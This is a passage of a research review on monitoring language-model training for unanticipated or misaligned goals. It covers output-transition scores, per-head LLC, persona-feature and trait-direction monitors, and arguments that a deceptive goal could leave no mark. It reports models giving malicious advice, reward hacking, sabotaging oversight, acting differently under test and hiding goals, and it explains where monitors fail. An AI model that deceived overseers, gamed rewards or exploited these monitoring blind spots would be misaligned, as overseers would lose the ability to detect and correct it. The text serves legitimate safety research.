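Changes in the weights may have no effect on what a model writes, so it can be useful to search the outputs directly. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method that physicists use to find transitions in materials. For each point in a run, they pool the model's outputs from the $L$ checkpoints before it and from the $L$ checkpoints after it. They then compute how well an ideal judge could tell from a piece of text which side it came from. If $P_1(x)$ and $P_2(x)$ are the probabilities of text $x$ before and after the point, and $q(x) = P_1(x)/(P_1(x)+P_2(x))$, the score is

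$$D = \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_1}\big[2q(x)-1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_2}\big[1-2q(x)\big]\Big).$$

The score is 0 if the outputs before and after a point in training are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. A model that answers "yes" 90% of the time before the point and 10% after it scores 0.64. A peak in the score marks a candidate transition. The formula does not refer to any particular behaviour, and nobody has to decide which answers are correct.

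The method can detect changes that nobody was looking for. Before applying it to training, Arnold and colleagues varied a number in the prompt and compared the outputs for neighbouring numbers. Every model they tested from the Pythia family showed a jump between 2020 and 2021, probably because the software that prepares text for these models stores numbers in this range as one token if they are below 2021 and as two tokens otherwise. Someone who saw only the jump might have suspected that the models treated 2021 differently because of something about that year.

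To study training, the team used Pythia checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps, with 20 prompts from web text and seven very short prompts, such as "I" and "?". With $L=6$, the scores peaked at the start of training and again at around step 80,000, close to when the weights of one layer changed rapidly. With $L=1$, the short prompts produced clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each of these peaks came from a single odd checkpoint, after which the outputs returned almost to what they had been before. The position of some peaks also depended on the prompt.

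### A circuit found head by head

The previous two methods divide a run by time. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) instead divided the network into parts, computing a separate LLC for each attention head. They used the same small language model in which the LLC had revealed five stages. The model has two layers of eight heads each.

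The calculation is the same as for the ordinary LLC, except that the sampler moves only the weights of one head. The observer also chooses the text used to compute the loss. On ordinary training text, the result indicates how complex the head is, while on computer code it indicates how much information the head holds about patterns in code. Two induction heads had almost identical values on ordinary text at the end of training but clearly different values on code. The team looked at the examples on which the model's predictions worsened most when they removed each head, and found that one head was indeed more involved with punctuation and syntax.

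Plotted over training, the 16 curves fell into groups that matched the types Wang and colleagues had separately assigned to the heads based on what they did at the end of training. Two heads attended to the previous token, one attended to the current token, two were induction heads, and eleven mostly predicted multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "neither … nor". One multigram head appears to have started out attending to blank spaces, and removing it had a distinctive effect on the loss for much of training. This did not show up in its LLC curve, which looked much like those of the other multigram heads in its layer.

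The team then found a circuit they had not known about. They already knew that for part of its training the two-layer model behaves like a one-layer model. Wang and colleagues reasoned that when this similarity ended, heads in different layers might begin to work together on more complex multigrams, and that this might displace simpler ones. To test this, they trained a one-layer model, then computed the LLC of each head in the two-layer model on text from the one-layer model. A fall relative to the ordinary LLC would mean that the head was losing information about simple patterns.

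All the heads showed such a fall, and it was largest in a group that included the previous-token, current-token and induction heads. This was unsurprising for those heads, because their functions had changed, but the group also contained the first-layer multigram heads, which seemed to have predicted multigrams throughout training. The team suspected that the multigram heads had begun to pass information to the second layer, and tested this with standard methods. One second-layer head had learned to match brackets. When the researchers cut off its input from the multigram heads, it got worse at matching nested brackets, starting at the point in training they had predicted. The effect on brackets without nesting was small by the end of training.

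This is probably the best example so far of a general measure leading researchers to a mechanism they had not listed. They did not specify a type of head, and the measure led them to heads they would otherwise have passed over. But they had a hypothesis about what kind of change to expect and when, and they chose the one-layer text to test it. An overseer worried about an unanticipated goal would have to choose a suitable comparison text without such a hypothesis.

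### What an observer could compute live

A computation is live if, at step $t$, it uses only the checkpoints up to $t$, and whole-run if it also uses later ones. A prospective measure must be live and have an alarm threshold fixed in advance. All four methods have parts that could run live, although the published analyses used complete runs.

| Method | Could run live | Used the complete run |
|---|---|---|
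| POLCA (Kangaslahti and colleagues) | Finding directions and adding up each example's loss along them | Dropping directions and examples; clustering the curves |
| Hidden Markov model (Hu and colleagues) | Assigning states in a new run, after fitting the model to earlier runs | Fitting the model; choosing the number of states |
| Comparing outputs (Arnold and colleagues) | Scoring a point, after a delay | Picking out the peaks |
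| LLC for each head (Wang and colleagues) | Computing the value for any head on any text | Clustering the curves; sorting heads by their final behaviour |

POLCA would need the most changes. An observer at step 5,000 could apply the directions found so far to the saved checkpoints and cluster the unfinished curves. But she couldn't tell which directions to drop, because one along which the loss has risen so far may prove useful later. POLCA also drops the examples whose loss rose along a direction, which in the arithmetic experiment removed nearly half of the digits on average. That makes sense for someone studying how a network learns, but an overseer might be especially interested in the examples on which the network was getting worse.

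A researcher could avoid some of this hindsight by choosing random directions before training. Using random directions, Kangaslahti and colleagues still found a cluster in which 90.2% of the digits involved a carry, so this result hardly depends on knowing the run's later curvature. However, random directions rarely revealed late breakthroughs. The team also tuned the clustering settings, and chose the type of direction from several candidates, to perform well on arithmetic. Those choices relied on hindsight about the arithmetic task, but the team could legitimately use that experience when applying similar settings to a new task, the Wikipedia model.

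A hidden Markov model also becomes fairer on a new run. Once researchers have fitted it to finished runs, they can compute the probability of each state from the new run's checkpoints so far. They would also need to take the scaling of the 14 statistics from the earlier runs, because Hu and colleagues scaled each run by its own average and spread, which aren't known until the run ends. But the model can only assign states it already has, so it would place a network that developed in an unfamiliar way in one of the familiar states. Researchers could instead flag a run as unusual when its statistics fit every state badly. Either version needs many earlier runs, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that training very large models with many seeds may be infeasible.

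Comparing outputs involves a trade-off between speed and reliability. With $L=6$ and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the last checkpoint needed to score a point comes 5,500 steps after it. With $L=1$, the delay is only 500 steps, but a single odd checkpoint can affect the score, and the observer has to wait for the next checkpoint to rule this out. In either case, the method detects a change in outputs that has already begun. It could give warning before a change that people would notice, but not before the first change in behaviour on the chosen prompts.

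The LLC of a single head is easier to use because computing it at step $t$ requires only that step's checkpoint and some text. An observer could in principle have seen the fall that led to the multigram circuit during the run. But she would have had to choose the one-layer text in advance and then decide that a fall in a few of the 16 heads deserved attention. Wang and colleagues say that they could not have clustered the heads confidently without seeing how the curves evolved over training. In a large model, the observer would also have to repeat the sampling for many more heads.

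### Clusters need affected examples

Even a live search can only group the examples the observer gives it. POLCA found carrying because roughly half of the tens and hundreds digits in its data involved a carry. If the team had tracked only sums without carries, such as 123 + 456, the search would have missed carrying. The network would still have learned to carry from its training data, but no group of tracked examples would have shared the corresponding drop in loss.

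Rare behaviour causes a similar problem. In the Wikipedia experiment, a cluster needed at least 300 of the 12,600 tokens, or about 2.4%. If a new disposition affected one token in 10,000, the sample would contain about one such token, and the observer would need about three million tokens to collect 300. Even that would not help if she raised the minimum cluster size in proportion to the data, as the team roughly did between its two experiments. She could keep the minimum low, but then more clusters would arise by chance, and somebody would have to examine them.

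The efficient solution is to collect more examples of the right kind, but nobody knows which kind that is for an unanticipated goal. The other methods that use text have the same limitation. Arnold and colleagues can detect a change only if their prompts bring it out. Wang and colleagues confirmed the role of their circuit with sentences full of nested brackets, which they wrote after they had begun to suspect what it did. The choice of data can therefore reintroduce a target even when a method's formula doesn't specify one.

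A search that uses only the weights avoids this requirement. Hu and colleagues found the fork between the BERT runs without showing the models any text. Because their method used no text, it didn't identify any sentences on which the two groups of models behaved differently, and it is still unclear what the fork means.

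## Monitoring for misaligned traits named in advance

Researchers who monitor for misalignment usually decide what to look for in advance, rather than finding a change and interpreting it afterwards. They name a trait they would object to, such as dishonesty, find a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with it, and follow that pattern across checkpoints. They can do this without knowing which circuit would produce the trait, as long as they have thought of the trait beforehand.

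### Emergent misalignment

Most of this research concerns what Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. In 2025, they fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

The effect also occurs outside code. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for quick ways to make money. Its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

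Emergent misalignment is useful for testing monitors because it surprised people when they first saw it, and researchers can now produce it on demand. But it is much easier to detect than a deceptive goal, because it shows up in the models' answers to a few open-ended questions.

### Persona features

The car-maintenance example comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The OpenAI team wanted to know what changes inside a model when narrow training makes it broadly malicious, so they looked at its activations, the numbers its layers pass on as it processes text.

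Activations are hard to read directly, so the team used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers hope that each direction, called a latent, will correspond to a recognisable concept. The team trained the autoencoder on ordinary text of the kind GPT-4o had first learned from, and obtained 2.1 million latents. They then searched for the relevant ones as follows:

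1. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and calculate how much the average activity of each latent increased.
2. Keep the 1,000 latents with the largest increases.
3. Add each latent's direction to the activations of the original model and see whether it becomes misaligned. Subtract the direction in the misaligned models and see whether they improve.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining latents most strongly.

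Ten latents passed the third step. The most powerful one, which the team named the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. The team suggests that the original model had learned to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give such advice.

Among the models the team examined, the increase in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. However, the team had selected this latent by comparing finished misaligned models with the original model on questions known to provoke misaligned behaviour, so it is a retrospective measure, even though the autoencoder was trained without any misaligned model.

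To check how much of this hindsight was necessary, the team repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent and three of the sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100 out of 2.1 million, a short enough list for a person to read. That person would then have to recognise which latents mattered. This is fairly easy for a latent that responds to talk of killing and assault, but a subtler goal might strengthen latents that look harmless. Step three also needs a grader that can detect the bad behaviour, and the team does not know how to do that step without one.

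Two findings suggest that the latent might be useful as a warning. In the first, the team fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data. With only 5% bad data, the latent's activity rose substantially while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. This experiment compared separate models trained on different mixtures, not successive checkpoints of one run. It therefore shows that the latent is more sensitive than the 44 questions, but not whether it rises earlier during training.

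The second finding concerns reward hacking. The team trained a model to cheat on coding tasks, and it also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona latent was more active than before the training. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more prone to sabotage oversight. A latent selected for one kind of misalignment had therefore responded to another kind that the main test missed. This is perhaps the study's most encouraging result for anyone worried about unanticipated goals, although it comes from a single preliminary experiment.

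Wang and colleagues propose using tools like these to build an unsupervised "early warning system" for unexpected misalignment. They acknowledge that their own case was favourable because the misbehaviour had already been identified, a grading program could detect it easily, and the fine-tuning was brief. The change they were looking for was also likely to be one of the largest inside the model. None of these advantages would apply to a goal that formed unnoticed during months of training.

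### Directions built from a description

Another way to find a direction in a model's activations is to start from a written description. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program can extract a persona vector using only a written description of the trait.

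To build the vector for "evil", for example, researchers collect pairs of responses from the model, one evil and one helpful. They discard pairs that are incoherent or fail to show the trait. If $\bar h_{\text{evil}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{helpful}}$ are the average activations over the two sets of responses, the persona vector is

$$v = \bar h_{\text{evil}} - \bar h_{\text{helpful}}.$$

To monitor a training run, they record the model's average activations $\bar h_k$ on a fixed set of prompts at checkpoint $k$ and compute how far these have moved along $v$ since the start:

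$$s_k = \frac{(\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Suppose activations consist of only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for evil responses and (1, 1) for helpful ones. The vector is then (2, 0). If fine-tuning moves the model's average from (1.2, 1) to (1.7, 4), the score is 0.5. The second number changes much more than the first, but that change is unrelated to evil as this vector defines it. An observer who measured only the total distance moved would get about 3.0 and would not know how to interpret it.

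This removes much of the hindsight in the OpenAI procedure. The vector can come from the model before fine-tuning, so building it doesn't require a finished misaligned model. Adding another trait requires little more than another description. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions a study that extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions.

The researcher still has to decide how much movement is too much.

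### Seven traits and 468 checkpoints

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this approach during training, in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that embody it and five that contradict it, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. They recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer, and averaged them separately for the two sets of instructions. The direction for the trait was the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1.

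At each checkpoint, the team ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and computed one number for its movement along each of the seven directions. None of the prompts mentions the traits, and the model doesn't have to write anything, so the measurement takes little compute.

The team applied this to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. They fine-tuned each model on seven datasets with three random seeds, saving a checkpoint every ten steps. They used four datasets for calibration: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture containing some compliance with harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics problems. They held out the other three for the test: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation from professionals, and number sequences with sinister associations.

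To label the checkpoints, they asked each one 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned. For each model, they fitted a random forest (a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees) to predict the percentage of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

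Of the 468 checkpoints on the held-out datasets, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and raised false alarms on five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

The measure is close to prospective by the standard set out at the start. The team took the trait directions from the original models, chose the 6% threshold using the calibration data, and used no later checkpoints. The choice of prediction method is less clear-cut, because the random forest had the highest balanced accuracy on the calibration data but another method had a higher AUROC. That other method would have raised 29 false alarms on the held-out data instead of five. The 468 checkpoints also come from only 36 runs, and neighbouring checkpoints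 in a run resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 468 independent checkpoints would.

### What the baselines show

Nghiem and colleagues compared their seven traits with several less targeted sets of features, some of which appear here.

| Information given to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven safety traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
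| Movement along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Movement along seven directions found by PCA | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Total distance moved | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Changes in 256 sparse-autoencoder latents | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. Here, it found the main directions in which the calibration models had moved, regardless of what they meant.

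The cleanest comparison is with seven traits unrelated to safety, such as formality, humour and creativity. The team extracted directions for these traits with a similar method, so they differed mainly in meaning. The monitor missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints with these directions and 43.9% with seven random ones, so naming relevant traits evidently helps a great deal.

The comparison doesn't show that monitors without a target don't work. Part of the gap depends on the threshold. Total distance moved has an AUROC of 0.959, meaning it ranks dangerous checkpoints above safe ones about 96% of the time. One version of the autoencoder monitor reached 0.975 but missed 41.9% of the dangerous checkpoints at the 6% threshold. Both monitors ranked checkpoints well, but their alarm thresholds were poorly set. The autoencoders were also too small to show much about what a good one could do.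 Each had 256 latents and took a few seconds to train, whereas OpenAI's had 2.1 million latents.

None of the monitors in the table was truly target-agnostic, because the team fitted all of them to checkpoints labelled with their rates of misalignment. Even the monitor based on total distance relied on these labels to establish how much movement tends to go with bad answers in each model. Without them, an overseer would have to treat any unusually large movement as suspicious.

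Two further experiments suggest that she would raise many false alarms. In the first, the team fine-tuned models on either reckless or safety-conscious stories about extreme sports, written in response to the same prompts. Only the reckless stories caused substantial misalignment, but the safety-conscious ones moved Llama 72% as far through the seven-trait space, and Qwen 65% as far. In the second, the team fine-tuned the models for 626 steps on a harmless dataset. An alarm based only on distance along the main axis of movement went off at about 69% of the checkpoints, none of which was dangerous.

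The full set of seven numbers worked well on the extreme-sports test, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints with 0.9% false alarms. In these experiments, it was easy to detect that a model had changed, and the traits helped identify which changes were bad.

The list of traits sometimes doesn't have to be very precise. A monitor that used only honesty missed six of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, and one that used honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility did exactly as well as one that used all seven traits. A monitor for honesty can therefore catch a model that has learned to give reckless financial advice, at least within this family of datasets. But a monitor that used harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness, the trio that had looked most robust on the calibration data, missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from Llama. Someone making a short list in advance could easily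 have picked the wrong three traits.

### Where the monitor fails

The monitor needs dangerous examples in its calibration data, but they don't have to be about the topic being tested. When the team left bad medical advice out of the calibration data and then tested the monitor on it, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. When the team removed all three datasets of harmful advice from an enlarged calibration set and tested the monitor on advice, it missed only 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. Removing the reckless sports stories as well raised that figure to 68%, because the calibration set then contained no dangerous examples for Qwen and Gemma and only three for Llama.

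Changing the model or the training method can also make the calibration unreliable. The team had used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, movement through the trait space levelled off within ten steps and the monitor missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models missed no dangerous checkpoints in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, but it missed all 55 in a version of Qwen of the same size. Recalibrating on the larger Qwen reduced the misses to 16.4%.

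A more serious failure for oversight came when the starting model was already misaligned. The monitor never raised an alarm, and recalibrating it did not produce a good balance between misses and false alarms. This makes sense because the monitor measures change from a baseline that includes whatever the model has already learned. It could completely miss a bad goal that formed before monitoring began.

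The monitor also gave almost no advance warning, with a median lead time of zero steps. In the 24 held-out runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four cases, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so they were early rather than mistaken. The team therefore recommends the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run behavioural tests.

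The monitor's training target, rather than the activations, may explain the lack of early warning. The researchers fitted the monitor to predict the current rate of bad answers, so a successful monitor would raise an alarm just as the rate crosses the threshold. A monitor fitted to predict the rate 20 steps later might find an earlier signal, if one exists. The labels are also rather coarse. With 72 usable answers, a checkpoint counts as dangerous once five are bad, so a single answer can shift when the change appears to happen by a checkpoint or more.

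### What comes first, the skill or the misalignment?

A measure can give lead time only if something happens before the misbehaviour. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested behaviour at successive checkpoints to find the order of events. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed.

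For each of the seven runs that became misaligned, the researchers found the last checkpoint at which the difference from its twin was not statistically significant. By then, the models had acquired an average of 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. One DeepSeek run reached 93.3% at step 8 of 40, and its alignment deteriorated sharply only afterwards.

This resembles grokking in that the model appears to have finished learning its task, yet further training changes its behaviour well outside that task. It also suggests that stopping once the model has learned the task is a simple precaution that requires no list of bad traits. In five of the seven runs, stopping at the last safe checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the skill.

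However, the researchers used an alignment test to find those checkpoints, which ranged from step 8 to step 36. Stopping at 90% of the skill would have been too late in the two remaining runs, where misalignment appeared after 75% and 87%. A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that nothing had changed, since the test used 720 completions per model and could have missed a weak or rare effect. It also did not measure the models' internals. OpenAI found that a latent can rise while the misalignment score is still zero, so a hidden build-up is plausible, but nobody has shown one here.

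This order does not always hold either. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after making only 38.6% of their progress on the task. Such advice is close to what the alignment test measures, so the skill and the misalignment were hard to separate. Two models trained on insecure code got worse on a test of truthfulness almost from the start, when one had acquired 5.9% of the coding skill and the other none. The researchers suggest that such models learn something general, like being deceptive, and that writing insecure code is only one instance of it.

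The skill and the misalignment can also appear together in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on such tasks. Its results on a range of misalignment tests worsened at about the point in training when it learned to cheat. Tracking the cheating would have given an overseer a useful signal but little or no advance warning. The overseer would also have needed to know what the cheats looked like, as the team did.

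A more general signal for reward hacking may be possible. Barez and colleagues describe a study that used diagnostics from reinforcement learning, such as how far the model had drifted, how varied its outputs were and how uncertain the reward estimates were. A predictor fitted to these diagnostics predicted future reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82. The diagnostics aren't specific to any one cheat, and unlike most monitors, the predictor is meant to flag hacking before it happens. But fitting it required past examples in which rewards rose while people would have judged the quality to be falling, so someone still had to measure quality separately from the reward.

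### A known concern instead of a known circuit

These monitors answer part of the original objection. Persona vectors and the seven trait directions come from a model that has not yet been fine-tuned, and researchers can find them without knowing how the model would implement dishonesty. This counters the first premise, that researchers derive progress measures from the finished mechanism. The monitors also weaken the second premise, that an overseer who has not anticipated a goal has nothing to look for. An overseer who did not foresee reckless financial advice might still catch it by monitoring honesty.

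Someone who names traits in advance still needs to be worried about roughly the right thing. All the held-out datasets came from research on emergent misalignment, and Nghiem and colleagues chose their traits when that phenomenon was already well known. Their results with humour and formality show what happens when the listed traits are the wrong ones. Nobody could have known beforehand how close an unexpected goal would be to honesty or corrigibility.

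Deception creates a further difficulty because of the labels. The monitor learns what danger looks like from models that gave bad answers to test questions. A model with a deceptive goal might answer all 72 questions impeccably. If it were among the calibration examples, it would carry the label "safe", and the monitor would learn to treat its internal profile as harmless. The team used activations rather than written answers partly to reduce this kind of problem, and it is possible that a model which hides its intentions in its answers would still move along the honesty direction. They leave deliberately hidden behaviour and models that recognise tests to future work. (Some forms of misalignment may also need only very small changes to the weights.)

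Developers' standard safety measures are still mainly behavioural. Barez and colleagues cite red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and safety training based on human feedback, and they consider both vulnerable to deceptive models. The internal monitors described here would supplement such tests, which is a sensible way to save money when the tests are reliable but expensive. If the monitor raised an alarm and the model then passed every test, the overseer would have to decide whether the alarm was false or the model was hiding something. The monitor's accuracy on openly misaligned models would not help much with that decision.

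## Why a deceptive goal might leave no mark on a general measure

Unlike a trait monitor, a general measure such as the LLC doesn't depend on labels that a deceptive model could corrupt by passing tests. There is still an argument that it would miss a deceptive goal:

1. Grokking ends in a visible success on held-out data, which confirms that the earlier signal meant something. A deceptive goal may never show up on any test.
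2. If two networks give the same outputs on the data a measure uses, any measure computed only from those outputs has the same value for both.
3. If the networks differ only on very rare inputs, their average losses are almost equal too.
4. The goal may reuse abilities the model already has, so little needs to change inside it.

If all of this is true, a general measure could stay flat while a deceptive goal formed. But some of the steps are less certain than others, and the last one may be wrong.

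### No final test

Nanda and colleagues could tell that their internal curves had tracked the development of a real solution because the modular-addition network eventually got nearly every held-out pair right. If accuracy had never risen, the same curves would have been an unexplained pattern in a failing network.

That confirmation may never come for a deceptive goal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists tests for goal-directed behaviour but says that none of them can check for deceptive alignment. A thought experiment in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) compares two AI gardeners. Alpha's goal has drifted from the natural look its owner wanted towards symmetry and visual impact. Beta wants efficiency but has learned that its owner would correct it for pursuing efficiency openly. While the owner is watching, Beta explains its choice of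 native plants in terms the owner would approve of. An owner who inspected the gardens could presumably notice Alpha's drift, but not Beta's real goal.

Without a visible change in behaviour, there is no lead time to measure and no obvious way to choose an alarm threshold. An overseer might see the measure change and have no behaviour to check it against.

However, the claim that the goal would never show is an empirical one. The model would have to recognise every test at every checkpoint, including tests that look like ordinary use. A model with a half-formed disposition might hide it badly. Researchers can also plant a goal and see whether colleagues who don't know about it can find it, which supplies the missing answer, at least for planted goals.

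### Equal outputs

Let $f_w(x)$ be the output on input $x$ of a network with weights $w$, and let $D$ be the data that a measure $M$ uses. If $M$ depends only on the outputs on $D$, then

$$f_w(x)=f_v(x)\ \text{ for every } x\in D \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M(w)=M(v).$$

This is a point of logic, and no experiment could overturn it. It applies to loss, accuracy and any comparison of the text that successive checkpoints produce. More data helps only if it includes an input on which the two networks differ.

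*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies models that respond with some randomness and can pick up cues about whether they are being tested. It proves that if two such models behave alike in every interaction a test can produce, no rule applied to the results can tell them apart better than guessing, because the possible results have the same probabilities for both. The paper presents this as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility, because the theorem assumes that such a pair of models exists. To show that training can make a model's behaviour depend on test cues, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently in equivalent contexts without the signal.

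He also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and deployment. Let $V$ be the largest possible difference in the probability of any set of actions, and let $I$ be the information that the model's cues carry about which situation it is in. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

If the cues carry no information, the model must behave the same way in both situations. If $I$ is 0.005 nats, no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in deployment than in testing. If the cues fully reveal the situation, $I$ is about 0.69 nats and the formula sets no limit on the difference. Realistic tests therefore limit deception, but a difference of 10 percentage points would be enough for an action that only has to succeed once.

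Measures that use weights or activations can differ even when the outputs are identical, but the difference may be meaningless. For example, suppose a neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, and has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Changing those weights to 2 and 0.5 leaves the network's output the same for every input but raises the sum of squared weights from 2 to 4.25.

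In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied small transformers that classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data contained no strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets.

The LLC can distinguish these two kinds of network. Wang and Murfet recomputed it on data with extra strings that were almost correctly nested, using only strings that both kinds of network classify identically. The LLC rose substantially for the networks that checked nesting and hardly at all for those that counted.

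The researchers, though, used the strings left out of training to tell the two kinds of network apart, and they chose the extra strings by comparing networks of both kinds. An overseer who fears an unanticipated goal has neither the inputs that would reveal it nor known examples to compare. Wang and Murfet also designed another set of extra strings to raise the LLC of the counting networks, but it lowered the LLC for all of them. Even knowing both algorithms, they could not reliably predict which way the measure would move.

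Even if the measure moved, the direction would be hard to interpret. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) describes how training could, at least for a while, prefer a simple, misaligned solution over a more accurate but complex one. The misaligned solution would have the lower LLC, so someone who expected a bad goal to add complexity would be looking for a rise and could see a fall. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues still want researchers to study internal structure, because they think differences in how networks generalise come from differences in their internal algorithms.

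### One input in a million

Two networks don't need identical outputs to look the same on average. Suppose a new disposition changes a model's behaviour on one input in a million and raises the loss there by 5. That is a large change for the input concerned. If the model gave the expected next word a probability of 74% before, it now gives it 0.5%. But the average loss rises by only

$$\frac{5}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.000005.$$

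Ordinary training easily hides a change of this size. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model with a small LoRA adapter and compared the adapter's weights every five steps. They disregarded movements shorter than 0.0035 as noise. If the loss has a slope of 0.01 along a movement of that length, it changes by 0.000035, seven times the effect of the new disposition. This assumed slope is cautious. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, cite training of language models with 7 and 70 billion parameters in which the steepest slope was usually below 10, which is a thousand times 0.01.

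An observer could look at the largest change on any single input instead of the average, but this would work only if her sample included an affected input. If about one input in a million is affected, a random sample of a million has a 37% chance of containing none, and she would need about three million to be 95% sure of at least one. If the disposition responds only to something that first occurs after deployment, no sample of the training data will contain it.

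### What this means for the LLC

The LLC depends on how the loss changes around a checkpoint, so a rare behaviour can affect it only as far as it affects the loss. Even a tiny effect can matter to the exact LLC, because it describes what happens as the permitted loss shrinks to zero, but researchers estimate the LLC at a finite resolution.

A network with a single weight $w$ shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that common inputs have a loss of $w^4$ and that one input in a million adds $5w^2$ to its own loss. The average loss is then almost exactly $w^4 + 0.000005w^2$. Ignoring the pull that keeps the sampler near the checkpoint, the results are:

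| | Common inputs only | With the rare input |
|---|---|---|
| Exact LLC | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Estimate with $n\beta = 10$ | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Estimate with $n\beta = 72{,}400$ | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The rare input doubles the exact LLC because $0.000005w^2$ is larger than $w^4$ near zero, but only when $w$ is within about 0.002 of zero. The sampler typically moves about 0.33 away in the first setting and 0.035 in the second, so the rare input barely affects the estimate. With $\beta = 1/\ln n$, the estimate would approach 0.5 only with trillions of examples.

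Chen and Murfet prove a more general result, which bounds how much the LLC estimate can change when small patterns are removed from the data. One part of the bound is $2n\beta B$, where $B$ limits the change in the average loss. With $n\beta = 10$, the value they report for recent experiments on the language model Pythia-6.9B, and $B = 0.000005$, this part is 0.0001. The other part depends on how much the patterns affect the gradients, and a small change in loss does not guarantee a small change in the gradients. The theorem also requires the curvature of the loss surface to stay within a limit, which is 30 in the Pythia setting. The largest curvature in one small image classifier was 150, and Chen and Murfet found no curvature estimates for large transformers.

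This makes it unlikely that an overseer would see the rare inputs themselves change the LLC. But an honest and a deceptive network would have different weights, so their LLCs could still differ on common inputs alone, as they did for the bracket networks. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares the same weights with and without the rare patterns.

### Reusing what is already there

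If an honest model could become deceptive through a very small internal change, even measures that use the weights might miss it. Research on emergent misalignment shows how little may be enough. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of LoRA. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W + s\,b\,a^{\top},$$

where $b$ is a column of numbers, $a^{\top}$ is a row and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, the adapter has 10,240 adjustable numbers, compared with 26 million in the full matrix. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, down to a single adapter of this kind.

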